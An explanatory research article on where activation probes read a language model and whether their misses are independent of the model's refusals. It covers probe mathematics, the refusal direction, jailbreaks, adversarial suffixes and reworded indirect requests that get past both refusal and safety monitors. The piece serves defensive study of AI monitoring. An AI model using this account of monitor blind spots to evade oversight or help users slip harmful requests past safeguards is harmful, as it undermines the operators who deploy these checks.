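# Where activation probes read a language model, and whether the choice makes them independent of refusal

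## Probes, refusal, and where in a model a probe can read

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal states as input and returns a score for some property of the conversation, such as whether the user wants help with something harmful. Companies that run chat models use probes to guard against misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models.

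Probes are attractive because they add little to the cost of running a model. A second language model that checks every conversation can double that cost. A probe reuses numbers that the monitored model already has to compute to reply, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a saving of about six orders of magnitude over medium-sized language-model monitors of comparable accuracy.

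Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A probe is most useful when the model fails to refuse one, and whether the probe works in those cases may depend on which of the model's many internal states it reads.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. The vector that belongs to one token, as it changes on the way up, is that token's residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. Attention adds information from other tokens. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token at a time, adds the result of its own calculation. With h for the vector at one position, a layer does this:

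h ← h + Attention(vectors at this position and all earlier ones)

h ← h + MLP(h)

Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so a feature written by an early layer stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. *Talking Heads* traced features that earlier layers write into a small part of the stream and later layers read. It builds on the idea of communication channels between layers in Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Because models have different numbers of layers, researchers usually compare them by relative depth, from 0% at the input to 100% at the output.

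Attention in these models is causal, which means that a token's vectors at every layer depend only on that token and the ones before it.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at a position into a probability for every possible next token. It processes all the tokens of a prompt in a single pass, and the prediction at the last position supplies the first token of the reply. The model then generates the rest one token at a time, appending each new token and running it through the layers to predict the next. A probe that reads only the prompt can therefore finish before the user sees any of the reply.

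Software wraps the user's request in a chat template, a set of tokens that mark who is speaking and are the same for every request. A marker opens the user's turn, the request follows, and further markers close that turn and open the assistant's. In Llama-3, a family of open models from Meta, five template tokens come between the end of the request and the start of the reply.

### From a vector to a score

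The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the vector h by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe flags the conversation. Many probes first pass the score through a sigmoid function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the items. To fit the probe, a researcher collects labeled prompts, records the model's vectors for each, and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Probes usually read a single layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B after testing which layer worked best on held-out parts of their training data.

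A cruder method needs no fitting at all. Take the average vector for harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones:

d = mean(h over harmful prompts) − mean(h over harmless prompts)

This difference of means is a direction in the residual stream, and it can serve as w. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the harmful prompts average (5, 2) while the harmless ones average (1, 2). Then d is (4, 0), and setting b to −12 makes the score zero halfway between the two averages. A new prompt at (4, 7) scores 16 − 12 = 4, so the probe classifies it as harmful. Its second number is unusual but doesn't affect the score, because both groups have the same average there.

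On small training sets, a linear probe and a difference of means can give nearly the same direction. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, fitted linear probes to 200 prompts and compared the learned directions with the differences of means. The median cosine similarity was 0.999, where 1 means the two directions are identical.

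Both methods pick up whatever separates the two sets of examples, intended or not. If the model refuses every harmful example and answers every harmless one, the direction between the sets may track harm, refusal, or a blend of the two, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which.

### Hits, false alarms and AUROC

For example, a probe might give four harmful prompts scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmless prompt that scored 0.7 was a question about how to kill a stalled computer program. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags three of the four harmful prompts, a hit rate of 75%, and one of the five harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but lowers the hit rate to 50%.

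AUROC measures the ranking without using a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85, compared with an expected 0.5 for random scoring.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many of its targets at the thresholds an operator could accept. McKenzie and colleagues' preferred probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On their test data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the target conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Even that false-alarm rate means 10,000 wrong flags for every million harmless prompts, which is a lot for a large service. Probes look better as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a check that uses more compute,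 and both McKenzie and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues recommend this use.

### Refusal and the refusal direction

Developers train refusal into a model after it has learned to predict text. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this to 150 small models, following a typical open recipe. They fine-tuned the models on example conversations that included safety data, then trained them on pairs of replies to favour the better one. They tested all the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. Nearly the same jailbreaks worked on two models from the same pretraining run, with a correlation of 0.984. For models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. The gaps in a model's refusals are therefore partly specific to that model, and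 some seem to originate before safety training.

Safety training appears to change how a model responds to harmful prompts more than how well it recognises them. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models before and after safety training. Linear probes could already distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones before the training, and the training did not systematically improve this. In all 18 models, it increased how strongly the MLPs pushed the output towards refusal words when the prompt was harmful.

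Researchers often detect refusals by searching replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This search takes little compute but is somewhat unreliable, because a reply can apologise and then help anyway, or decline in words that are not on the list. A quicker proxy, which doesn't require generating a reply, is the total probability of the few tokens that a given model tends to begin its refusals with.

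In 2024 the mechanism behind all this looked surprisingly simple. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference of means at every layer, for every template token after the instruction. That gave a large set of candidate directions for each model. They tried out each candidate, looking for one whose removal stopped the model from refusing and whose addition made it refuse, with little effect on anything else. To remove a direction r of length 1, they subtracted from every vector the part that lies along it:

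h ← h − (h · r) r

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the chosen direction reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding the direction caused refusals of harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does when someone adds or removes it. Arditi and colleagues conceded that it might equally represent "harm" or "danger". They could hardly distinguish these possibilities with their data, because they had dropped harmful instructions that a model seemed unlikely to refuse and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. Their search for the direction also left out the request itself and the top fifth of the layers. Within those limits, the selected direction came from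 the last template token in nine of the 13 models. Across all 13, its relative depth ranged from 26% to 78%.

A single direction still explains much of safety refusal, which is the kind that matters for misuse, but later work shows that it is not a complete explanation. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several that control refusal independently of one another, as well as cones of directions that all control it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them raised refusals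 of harmful and benign prompts by similar amounts, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Removing a direction had a more selective effect. Without the safety direction, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety sets. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found one dominant direction common to refusals for safety and refusals for lack of knowledge, with parts specific to each type.

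### The grid of layers and positions

A probe's designer has to choose a layer and a token position. The table shows how much of the request "Name three yellow fruits" the state in each cell can reflect, using the Llama-3 template and one token per word. Template tokens are in italics, and the table omits the markers that open the user's turn.

| Relative depth | Name | three | yellow | fruits | *end of user's turn* | *assistant header (3 tokens)* | *line break* |
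|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (last layer) | first word | two words | three words | whole request | whole request | whole request | whole request; produces the first reply token |
| 50% | first word | two words | three words | whole request | whole request | whole request | whole request |
| 0% (input) | this token only | this token only | this token only | this token only | this token only | this token only | this token only |

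The smallest Llama-3 chat model that Arditi and colleagues tested has 32 layers, so even these nine positions give a probe 288 places to read. Real prompts run to thousands of tokens and give it many more.

Two columns matter more than the rest. "Fruits" is the last instruction token, meaning the final token of the user's request. No state before it can reflect the whole request, so a probe that reads only "yellow" will miss any harm that enters with the final word. The line break is the last template token. The model computes the first token of its reply from the last-layer state there, so if the reply is going to open with a refusal, Mishra and colleagues point out, the refusal must be readable in that state. It need not be readable in lower layers of the same column. Every chat template has both columns, but the tokens between them vary. In some of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the template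 ends in an empty reasoning block when reasoning is switched off.

Because attention is causal, the model's state at the last instruction token doesn't indicate that the token is the last. If the user had gone on to write "for a lunchbox", the vectors at "fruits" would have been exactly the same. The model can detect the end of the request only from the template tokens that follow. If a user adds text after a harmful request, the last instruction token is then at the end of the added text, and the probe reads there instead.

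The template tokens themselves carry no information about the request, so any request-specific content in their states comes from earlier positions through attention. Some evidence suggests that refusal forms at these positions. Zhao and colleagues observed in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (2025) that models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when the template tokens after the instruction are missing.

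Each token of the reply adds a column on the right. The states in these columns can reflect the whole prompt and what the model has written so far. If the model reasons before it answers, the columns for the reasoning come first, followed by those for the visible answer.

The points above concern only what a state could contain, so experiments are needed to determine what it does contain and whether a linear probe can extract it.

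### Why an operator wants different failures

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other ten. If a probe also catches 90, its value as a backstop depends on which ten it misses. It adds nothing if it misses the ten that the model answers, but if the model refuses the ten that the probe misses, the two defences together stop all 100.

Models often fail to refuse far more than ten in a hundred harmful requests. Mishra and colleagues tested 15 open models on reworded requests, some of them placed inside persuasive arguments or jailbreaks. The median model refused about one in three harmful prompts and about one in twenty benign ones. A probe that makes the same mistakes as the model does not help correct them.

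A probe can fail on the same harmful requests that a model fails to refuse. Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix, a string of text that makes a model comply when it is appended to a harmful request, in a small Qwen model. With the suffix in place, the activation along the refusal direction at the last token almost vanished, and harmful requests looked much like harmless ones along that direction. A probe that scored prompts along it would have failed when the model did. This result covers only one suffix and one model, but the reasoning is general, because a probe that in effect reads refusal will miss the harmful requests that the model is about to answer.

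The proposed way to make probes independent of refusal is to read activations earlier. Zhao and colleagues argue that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and several recent studies report that recognition of harm comes before refusal. Weng and colleagues find that harm recognition improves most in early attention, while most of the push towards refusal comes from late MLPs. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar split between middle and late layers in a multilingual model. *SafeDepth* (2026) found that even when a probe at layer 16 clearly identified prompts as harmful, skipping or running a single later layer could reverse whether the model refused.

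The hypothesis is that a model represents a request as harmful before it computes a refusal, so a probe that reads the earlier stage should keep working when refusal fails. "Earlier" can mean a lower layer or an earlier token, such as the last instruction token instead of the last template token. For the prediction to hold, the jailbreak must also take effect after the point where the probe reads, and the signal at that point must track harm even when the wording changes. A probe that has only learned how harmful requests are usually worded would be independent of refusal but would still miss disguised ones.

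## What it means for a probe to fail independently of refusal

"Independent" can mean at least four things here, and a probe can be independent of refusal in one sense and not in the others.

- Geometric independence: the probe's weight vector w is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction r, so their cosine similarity is close to zero.
- Statistical independence: among harmful prompts, the probe misses the ones the model answers no more often than the ones it refuses.
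- Causal independence: making the model refuse or comply, with the prompt unchanged, leaves the probe's score unchanged.
- Adversarial independence: an input that someone builds to defeat one of the two does not defeat the other as well.

An operator who wants a probe to catch what refusal misses needs statistical independence on ordinary traffic and adversarial independence against determined attackers. Angles between the probe's direction and the refusal direction, and interventions on the model's states, are only indirect evidence for either.

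### Why right angles are not enough

Geometric independence is the easiest kind to measure, because it takes only two vectors. It does have one real consequence. If w · r = 0, removing the refusal direction from a state h doesn't change the probe's score at that layer:

w · (h − (h · r) r) = w · h − (h · r)(w · r) = w · h

A probe can miss the same harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, even when the probe's direction is at right angles to the refusal direction. Suppose a state has two numbers, the probe flags a prompt when the first is above 2, and the model refuses when the second is above 2. If blunt harmful requests produce states near (5, 5) and indirect ones produce states near (1, 1), the probe and the model both catch the blunt requests and both miss the indirect ones.

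Two random directions in a language model's residual stream are also likely to be nearly at right angles. In Llama-3-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarity is usually within about 0.03 of zero.

The formula also doesn't carry over to later layers, because each layer computes its additions from the whole state. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-of-means direction. When they removed either direction, the other weakened in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that removing one direction leave the cosine similarity between the model's state and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They found directions that nearly met it, but only by penalizing violations during the search. An attacker can still affect such a direction through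 the prompt. Adversarial suffixes that the researchers trained to suppress one of these directions both suppressed it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

A score can be causally independent of refusal and still correlate with it. A TF-IDF classifier scores a text by its weighted word counts, without using the model, so changing whether the model refuses can't change the score. Yet when Mishra and colleagues compared harmful prompts that a model had refused with harmful prompts it had answered, the refused prompt scored higher 62% of the time for the median model. The wording that makes the classifier rate a request as more harmful also tends to make models refuse it.

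Statistical independence holds only for the kind of input on which it was measured. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions before they run. One was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The patterns and the judges missed largely different actions. But Yang warns that an attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them, and can design the same text to fool the judges.

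*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) separates three quantities that are easy to confuse in the adversarial case: whether the same harmful requests can get past each defence when the attacker tailors the wording to that defence, whether both defences miss the same input, and how often an attacker beats the two when they run together. None of these determines the others. For example, two defences might each be beatable on every request, but only by wordings that the other would catch.

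### Counting the prompts that pass both

Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful prompts. It answers 100 of them, and the probe misses 100. If the probe fails independently of refusal, it misses a tenth of the prompts the model answers and a tenth of those it refuses, so 10 prompts get past both. If instead 60 of the probe's misses are among the 100 prompts the model answers, 60 get past both.

| | Independent misses | 60 shared misses |
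|---|---|---|
| Probe's hit rate on all 1,000 prompts | 90% | 90% |
| Hit rate on the 900 the model refuses | 90% | 96% |
| Hit rate on the 100 the model answers | 90% | 40% |
| Prompts that pass both | 10 | 60 |

A standard evaluation reports only the top row, where the two probes look identical.

For two defences with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of prompts that pass both is

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

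where ρ is the correlation between the misses. In the example this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so 60 shared misses correspond to a correlation of about 0.56.

Yang's safeguards include one pair close to each column. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. The text patterns missed 13.4%. Together, the text patterns and a judge that missed 10.5% let 1.3% through, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

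Misses can also coincide more often than chance predicts when the two defences are unconnected, because some prompts are harder for both. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 prompts are easy to recognise as harmful and 500 are hard. The model and the probe each miss 2% of the easy prompts and 18% of the hard ones, which again makes 100 misses each. If the misses are independent within each group, 0.2 easy prompts and 16.2 hard ones are expected to pass both defences. That is about 16 in total, compared with 10 if the misses were independent across all 1,000 prompts.

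Shared difficulty can account for much more than that. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked several safeguards separately and found that they tended to fail on the same harmful requests. On a weakly safety-trained model, accounting for how easily each request succeeded against the model without safeguards removed 71% of the association among safeguards, excluding the guard model, a separate classifier that blocked almost everything. On a model that refuses more readily, the same adjustment removed 34%.

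The cause of 60 shared misses makes no difference to an operator, but it matters to someone choosing where a probe should read. If the probe is in effect reading the refusal decision, and so misses the prompts the model answers, a different layer or token might fix the problem. Moving the probe will help much less if the probe and the model both fail because the prompts are hard to recognise.

### A score as a mixture of judgment and plan

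Mishra and colleagues built their study around this distinction. They treat the score s that a probe on model m gives to prompt x as a mixture:

s(x) = a · J(x) + b · P(x) + noise

J is the model's judgment of the request, which combines features such as the topic, the act requested and the context. P is the model's plan to refuse, defined as any quantity that rises with the probability of refusal. A score is called faithful to the extent that J dominates it.

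A score with a large b can still be useful. It can also pick out prompts that the model answered but came close to refusing, so it may catch more than the refusals do. But it can't catch a request that the model is fully willing to answer, and it rises on harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

Nobody can simply solve for a and b, because the model computes its plan from many of the same features as its judgment. Accuracy against harm labels doesn't separate the two either. On ordinary test prompts, the median model in the study refused 94% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. For a model with those rates, a score of 1 for every refusal and 0 for every answer would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.94 − 0.01) / 2, or about 0.97, even though it contains no information about the model's judgment beyond the refusal itself. A test that separates them has to use prompts where the model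 answers harmful requests or refuses harmless ones, or prompts that some models refuse and others answer.

Mishra and colleagues looked for such prompts with 15 open chat models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, with up to 32 billion parameters. They applied 19 scoring methods at both the last instruction token and the last template token, for a total of 38 "readers". The methods were linear probes, probes with one hidden layer, and scores based on class averages, including four refusal directions.

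One of their two main test sets contains 410 harmful and 638 harmless prompts from sources not used in training. The models refuse between 198 and 340 of the harmful prompts and between 23 and 123 of the harmless ones. The other, the rewording set, contains requests whose wording suggests the wrong class. Its 1,712 harmful requests use slang, misspellings and similar surface changes (662), persuasive arguments (750), or jailbreak wrappers (300). Of its 536 harmless requests, 300 also have jailbreak wrappers. The other 236 are everyday instructions with a word or two changed to sound violent or criminal, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

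### Comparing a model with its peers

The TF-IDF result shows that holding the harm label fixed does not isolate the plan, because some requests look more refusable than others to any reader. The researchers therefore measured how refusable each prompt is by its consensus value, which for a given model is the share of the other models that refuse the prompt. If seven of the other 14 models refuse each of two harmful prompts, and this model refuses only one of them, we would not expect a faithful score to be higher on the one it refused.

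They used this control in a regression:

log-odds of refusal = β₀ + β₁ · harm label + β₂ · score + β₃ · consensus

Each one-standard-deviation increase in the score multiplies the odds of refusal by e^β₂. For the TF-IDF classifier, the median β₂ was 0.39 without the consensus term and 0.09 with it, so this factor dropped from about 1.5 to 1.1. Most of the classifier's apparent link to each model's refusals came from properties of the prompts that all the models respond to.

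This control is imperfect, though, because consensus counts how many models refuse and ignores how close each one came to refusing. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta that reads only the text, still had a β₂ of 0.64 on the rewording set with harm and consensus held fixed. A positive coefficient therefore doesn't prove that a probe reads the model's decision. It has to be compared with the coefficients of scores computed without access to the model.

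A related test compares refused and answered prompts that come from the same class, such as the harmful prompts, and have the same consensus value. It measures how often the refused prompt gets the higher probe score. A value of 0.5 means the score is no better than chance at identifying which prompt this model refused.

### The disagreement statistic

The main test compares two models directly. Take models A and B, and keep only the prompts that exactly one of them refuses. On these prompts, let π(A) be the AUROC of A's score for A's refusals, meaning the probability that a prompt A refused scores higher than a prompt A answered. Define π(B) in the same way, with B's score and B's refusals. The disagreement statistic is

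Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

Four invented prompts are enough to see how it behaves.

| Prompt | Refused by | One score for both models | Probe on A | Probe on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A only | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | B only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | B only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The single score could come from a text classifier. A prompt that A refused can be paired with one that B refused in four ways. A's prompt scores higher in three of these pairs, so π(A) is 0.75. B's prompt scores higher in the other, so π(B) is 0.25 and Π is zero. Π is also zero for any other score that ignores the models, because every pair that counts towards π(A) counts against π(B). The score might favour the prompts A refuses, perhaps because A refuses the more alarming ones, but that advantage cancels in the sum.

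With separate probes, A's probe ranks both of A's refusals above both of B's, so π(A) = 1. B's probe ranks B's refusal above A's in three of the four pairs, so π(B) = 0.75. Π is now 0.75 because each probe tends to rank its own model's refusals higher.

Anything the two models share cancels out, so the statistic needs no separate control for harm or wording. It also works even when the models refuse at very different rates. Only the refusal labels themselves would reach Π = 1. As a more realistic reference, Mishra and colleagues used the probability that a model's reply begins with a typical refusal opener, which is a pure readout of the decision. Its median Π was 0.45 on the first test set and 0.49 on the rewording set, well below 1 because the labels depend on the whole reply and are noisy on disputed prompts. A richer readout could score higher. A probe with Π near zero is nearly uncoupled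 from its model's decision, and one near 0.45 follows the decision about as closely as the first token does.

### The gain over refusal at a matched false-alarm rate

Besides coupling, an operator wants to know whether the probe catches more than the model's refusals already do. Any probe catches more if it flags more prompts, so to make the comparison fair, Mishra and colleagues set each probe's threshold to flag exactly as many benign prompts as the model refuses.

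Let q be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. Let h_ref be the probe's hit rate on those prompts and h_ans its hit rate on the harmful prompts the model answers. The probe's overall hit rate is the weighted average of the two:

hit rate = q · h_ref + (1 − q) · h_ans

Subtracting the refusal's own hit rate, q, gives the gain:

gain = −q (1 − h_ref) + (1 − q) h_ans

The first term is the loss from refused prompts that the probe misses. The second is the benefit from answered prompts that it catches, which is the only possible source of a gain.

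For a class-average reader at the last template token, the medians across the 15 models were q = 0.32, h_ref = 0.94 and h_ans = 0.18. These give a loss of 0.32 × 0.06, about 0.02, and a benefit of 0.68 × 0.18, about 0.12, for a gain of roughly +0.10. The researchers report a median gain of +0.074 for this reader. The two figures can differ because the three medians can come from different models, so combining them need not give the median gain. The identity holds within each model. Qwen3-32B had values of 0.315, 0.96 and 0.18, which give +0.111, exactly the reported figure. Llama-3-8B refused far more, with q = 0.637, so its probe could lose more on refused prompts and gain less on answered ones. With hit rates of 0.88 and 0.12, its gain was −0.03.

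The gain measures how well a probe would do in place of refusal, not how much it adds to refusal. In the example of the 1,000 prompts, the model and the probe each catch 900, so the gain is zero whether 10 prompts pass both or 60 do. The share of prompts that passes both defences is (1 − q)(1 − h_ans). For Qwen3-32B, refusal alone let through 68.5% of the harmful reworded prompts, and adding the probe would have cut that to 56%. A probe with the same overall hit rate, but whose misses were independent of refusal, would have cut it to 39%. Running both defences also produces more false alarms than running either alone, up to twice as many at this threshold.

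### Karne's test on the requests a model answers

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured h_ref and h_ans directly and varied the wording of requests to find out what makes the two differ. The study worded each of 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks at three levels of explicitness: indirect (the aim is only implied), direct (the aim is stated plainly) and blunt. Language models wrote the two missing versions of each request, and two models, one of which was also the main writer, checked that the request was still the same. On a sample of 100, one human annotator agreed in 97 cases and the other in all 100.

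Karne sent every version to Google's Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 12 of the 647 requests in blunt form, 71 in direct form and 340 in indirect form. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer form. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated an answer harmful when judged against the original request, which suggests that the indirect versions were not just milder requests that deserved an answer.

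Karne then ran seven monitors on the same prompts, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary user messages. Four were guard models that read only the text, and three read Gemma's activations. These are the results on the indirect versions:

| Monitor | Reads | Hit rate, refused | Hit rate, answered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | text | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| WildGuard | text | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
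| Qwen3Guard | text | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Latent Guard | activations | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Linear probe | activations | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | activations | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |

Latent Guard compares a prompt's state with the average harmful and harmless states. The linear probe reads the last instruction token, and the attention probe learns a weighting over all the tokens. Four further probes had ratios between 2.7 and 5.7. All of these probes separated harmful from benign prompts well, with AUROCs of 0.90 or more, but they caught at most about a fifth of the requests that the model answered.

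Combining monitors helped little. Among the 344 requests that got past the model with softer wording, 15 of the 21 pairs of monitors missed more of the same requests than they would have if their misses were independent. The excess was usually modest. For example, WildGuard and the linear probe missed 210 of the same requests, compared with an expected 195.

Karne's explanation is that explicit wording drives both detection and refusal. As the wording became less explicit, Gemma's activity fell along both a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. For the 284 requests that Gemma refused when worded directly but answered when worded indirectly, the harmfulness reading dropped by 2.4 standard deviations of the benign prompts and the refusal reading by 5.0. This resembles the two-number example above, where the readings rise and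 fall together whatever the angle between their directions.

An intervention on one of the guards supports the explanation. Karne took the average shift in Qwen3Guard's activations from indirect to blunt versions and added it to the activations for indirect requests, without changing the text. The flag rate on requests that Gemma answered rose from 26% to 100%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. A shift computed only from harmless requests, rewritten at the same three levels, still raised the rate to 96%, so the guard seems to treat bluntness itself as a sign of harm. Karne did not repeat this on the probes, so the evidence there is only correlational.

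A backstop's usefulness depends on its hit rate on answered requests, and the ratio shows when a good overall hit rate hides a poor one on those requests. The ratio doesn't show why the rate is poor. Llama Guard 3 has the highest ratio in the table, 6.4, and it never sees Gemma's states, so a high ratio can arise without access to the refusal decision. Mishra and colleagues think that Karne's account fits probes at the last instruction token, but that probes at the last template token share the model's blind spots because they read the decision itself. Both mechanisms produce ratios above 1.

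Severity could also contribute to the gap, since the refused and answered requests at each level are different requests. The model might answer the milder ones while the monitors flag the worse ones. Karne checked this by splitting the results into eight categories of harm. Pooled over the four guards, the ratio stayed above 1 in every category, ranging from 1.13 to 1.88. Severity therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though requests within a category can still differ in severity.

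A monitor's ratio also depends on how it is measured. For the linear probe it was 13.5 at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 3.2 at 1% and 1.4 at 10%, and it must approach 1 as the threshold loosens and the probe flags nearly everything. Setting the 1% threshold on a different collection of user messages raised the ratio from 3.2 to 8.1. Llama Guard 3 had a ratio of 4.2 in Mishra and colleagues' study, which used different prompts, thresholds and rules for what counts as an answer. A low ratio doesn't show that a monitor is good, because one that flagged prompts at random would have the best possible ratio, 1.

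### What these tests cannot establish

All of these measures depend on labels for what the model did. Mishra and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. An outside language model reviewed 135 replies to harmful prompts that this search counted as answers, and classified only 13 as giving harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in other words. So the model did not really fail on some of the prompts that a probe seems to catch after a failure. For two of the 15 models, the labels were mostly wrong on disputed prompts, and the researchers left both out of the medians for Π, which cover the remaining 78 pairs. The matched thresholds are also weak because only about 24 flagged benign prompts determine them in the typical model.

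The tests are also observational, measuring whether scores and refusals vary together over a fixed set of prompts. Nobody in these comparisons changed a model's refusal to see whether the probe's score moved, or wrote prompts to defeat both the probe and refusal at once. The results are therefore evidence about statistical independence and leave causal and adversarial independence open. Passing the tests also doesn't show that a probe works well, since random scores would have an expected Π of zero.

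The most serious gap is that the disagreement statistic and the consensus control cannot detect a probe's reliance on a refusal plan that all the models share, because both remove whatever the models have in common. If every model plans to refuse roughly the same prompts, a probe could read that common part of the plan and still have a Π near zero. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this. They point out that every pair of their models disagreed on between 115 and 317 prompts, so the plans are far from identical, but the common part could still be large. Chang and colleagues' models tended to fail on the same jailbreaks even when they came from separate pretraining runs. A probe that had learned only the common plan would look independent of each model and would still miss the jailbreaks that work on nearly all of them. Ruling this out requires experiments that change a model's internal states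 and test whether its judgment of harm can change without changing its refusal.

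## Whether models represent harm separately from the decision to refuse

Zhao and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on three open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They concluded that the last instruction token mainly reflects whether a request is harmful, and that the last template token mainly reflects the decision to refuse.

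### Four groups of requests

To tell harm from refusal, Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, along with its mistakes, meaning harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. All of them were plain instructions without jailbreak wording. At each position, the researchers averaged the states of the two correctly handled groups and checked which average the mistakes were closer to. One version of their measure uses cosine similarity:

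s(h) = cos(h, mean of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, mean of answered harmless requests)

If states cluster by harm, a harmful request that the model answered should have a positive s. If they cluster by behaviour, its s should be negative. The two positions gave opposite results:

| Request | Model's response | Closer to, at the last instruction token | Closer to, at the last template token |
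|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | answered | refused harmful requests | answered harmless requests |
| Harmless | refused | answered harmless requests | refused harmful requests |

Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the tokens just before the end of the request. Only the last instruction token matched the harm pattern for both kinds of mistake in all the models.

The paper acknowledges another possible explanation for the pattern at the last template token. The states there might also cluster by harm, if the model misjudges the requests it handles wrongly. For example, it might answer a harmful request because it represents it as harmless by that point. Clustering alone can't rule this out.

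### The run without the template

Zhao and colleagues chose the two positions because the models refused far less often without the template tokens that follow the request. According to Mishra and colleagues, Zhao's group also used replies from a run without these tokens to classify requests as refused or answered at the last instruction token.

Mishra and colleagues repeated the run on 18 models and found a duller reason for the drop in refusals. Without the template, nothing marks the start of the assistant's turn, and many replies stopped making sense. A language model judged how coherent the replies were, and the researchers fitted this relation:

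change in refusal rate = −0.836 + 0.826 × coherence

By this formula, refusals would fall by only about 1 percentage point in a model whose replies stayed fully coherent, and by about 84 points in one whose replies lost all coherence. Coherence accounted for 88% of the variation in the drop in refusals (R² = 0.88), and compliance didn't rise. In Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests in the "answered" group grew from 39 with the template to 226 without it, but the share with real compliance fell from 88% to 10%, so the number of real answers fell from about 34 to 23.

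This also undermines the clustering result at the last instruction token. Because attention is causal, the state there is the same whether or not template tokens follow. If the model would normally refuse a harmful request but produces nonsense without the template, the request is counted in the "answered harmful" group with the same state it would have had in the refused group. It therefore lies close to the refused requests. A group made up largely of such cases would produce the pattern in the table even if the state represented only a decision to refuse.

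The two positions still differ when the labels are better. Mishra and colleagues recorded the replies of 15 models under the full template and scored the prompts at both positions with Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' detector. When the model refused one of two harmful prompts with the same consensus value and answered the other, the refused prompt scored higher in 59% of pairs at the last instruction token and in 76% at the last template token. For pairs of harmless prompts, the figures were 62% and 80%.

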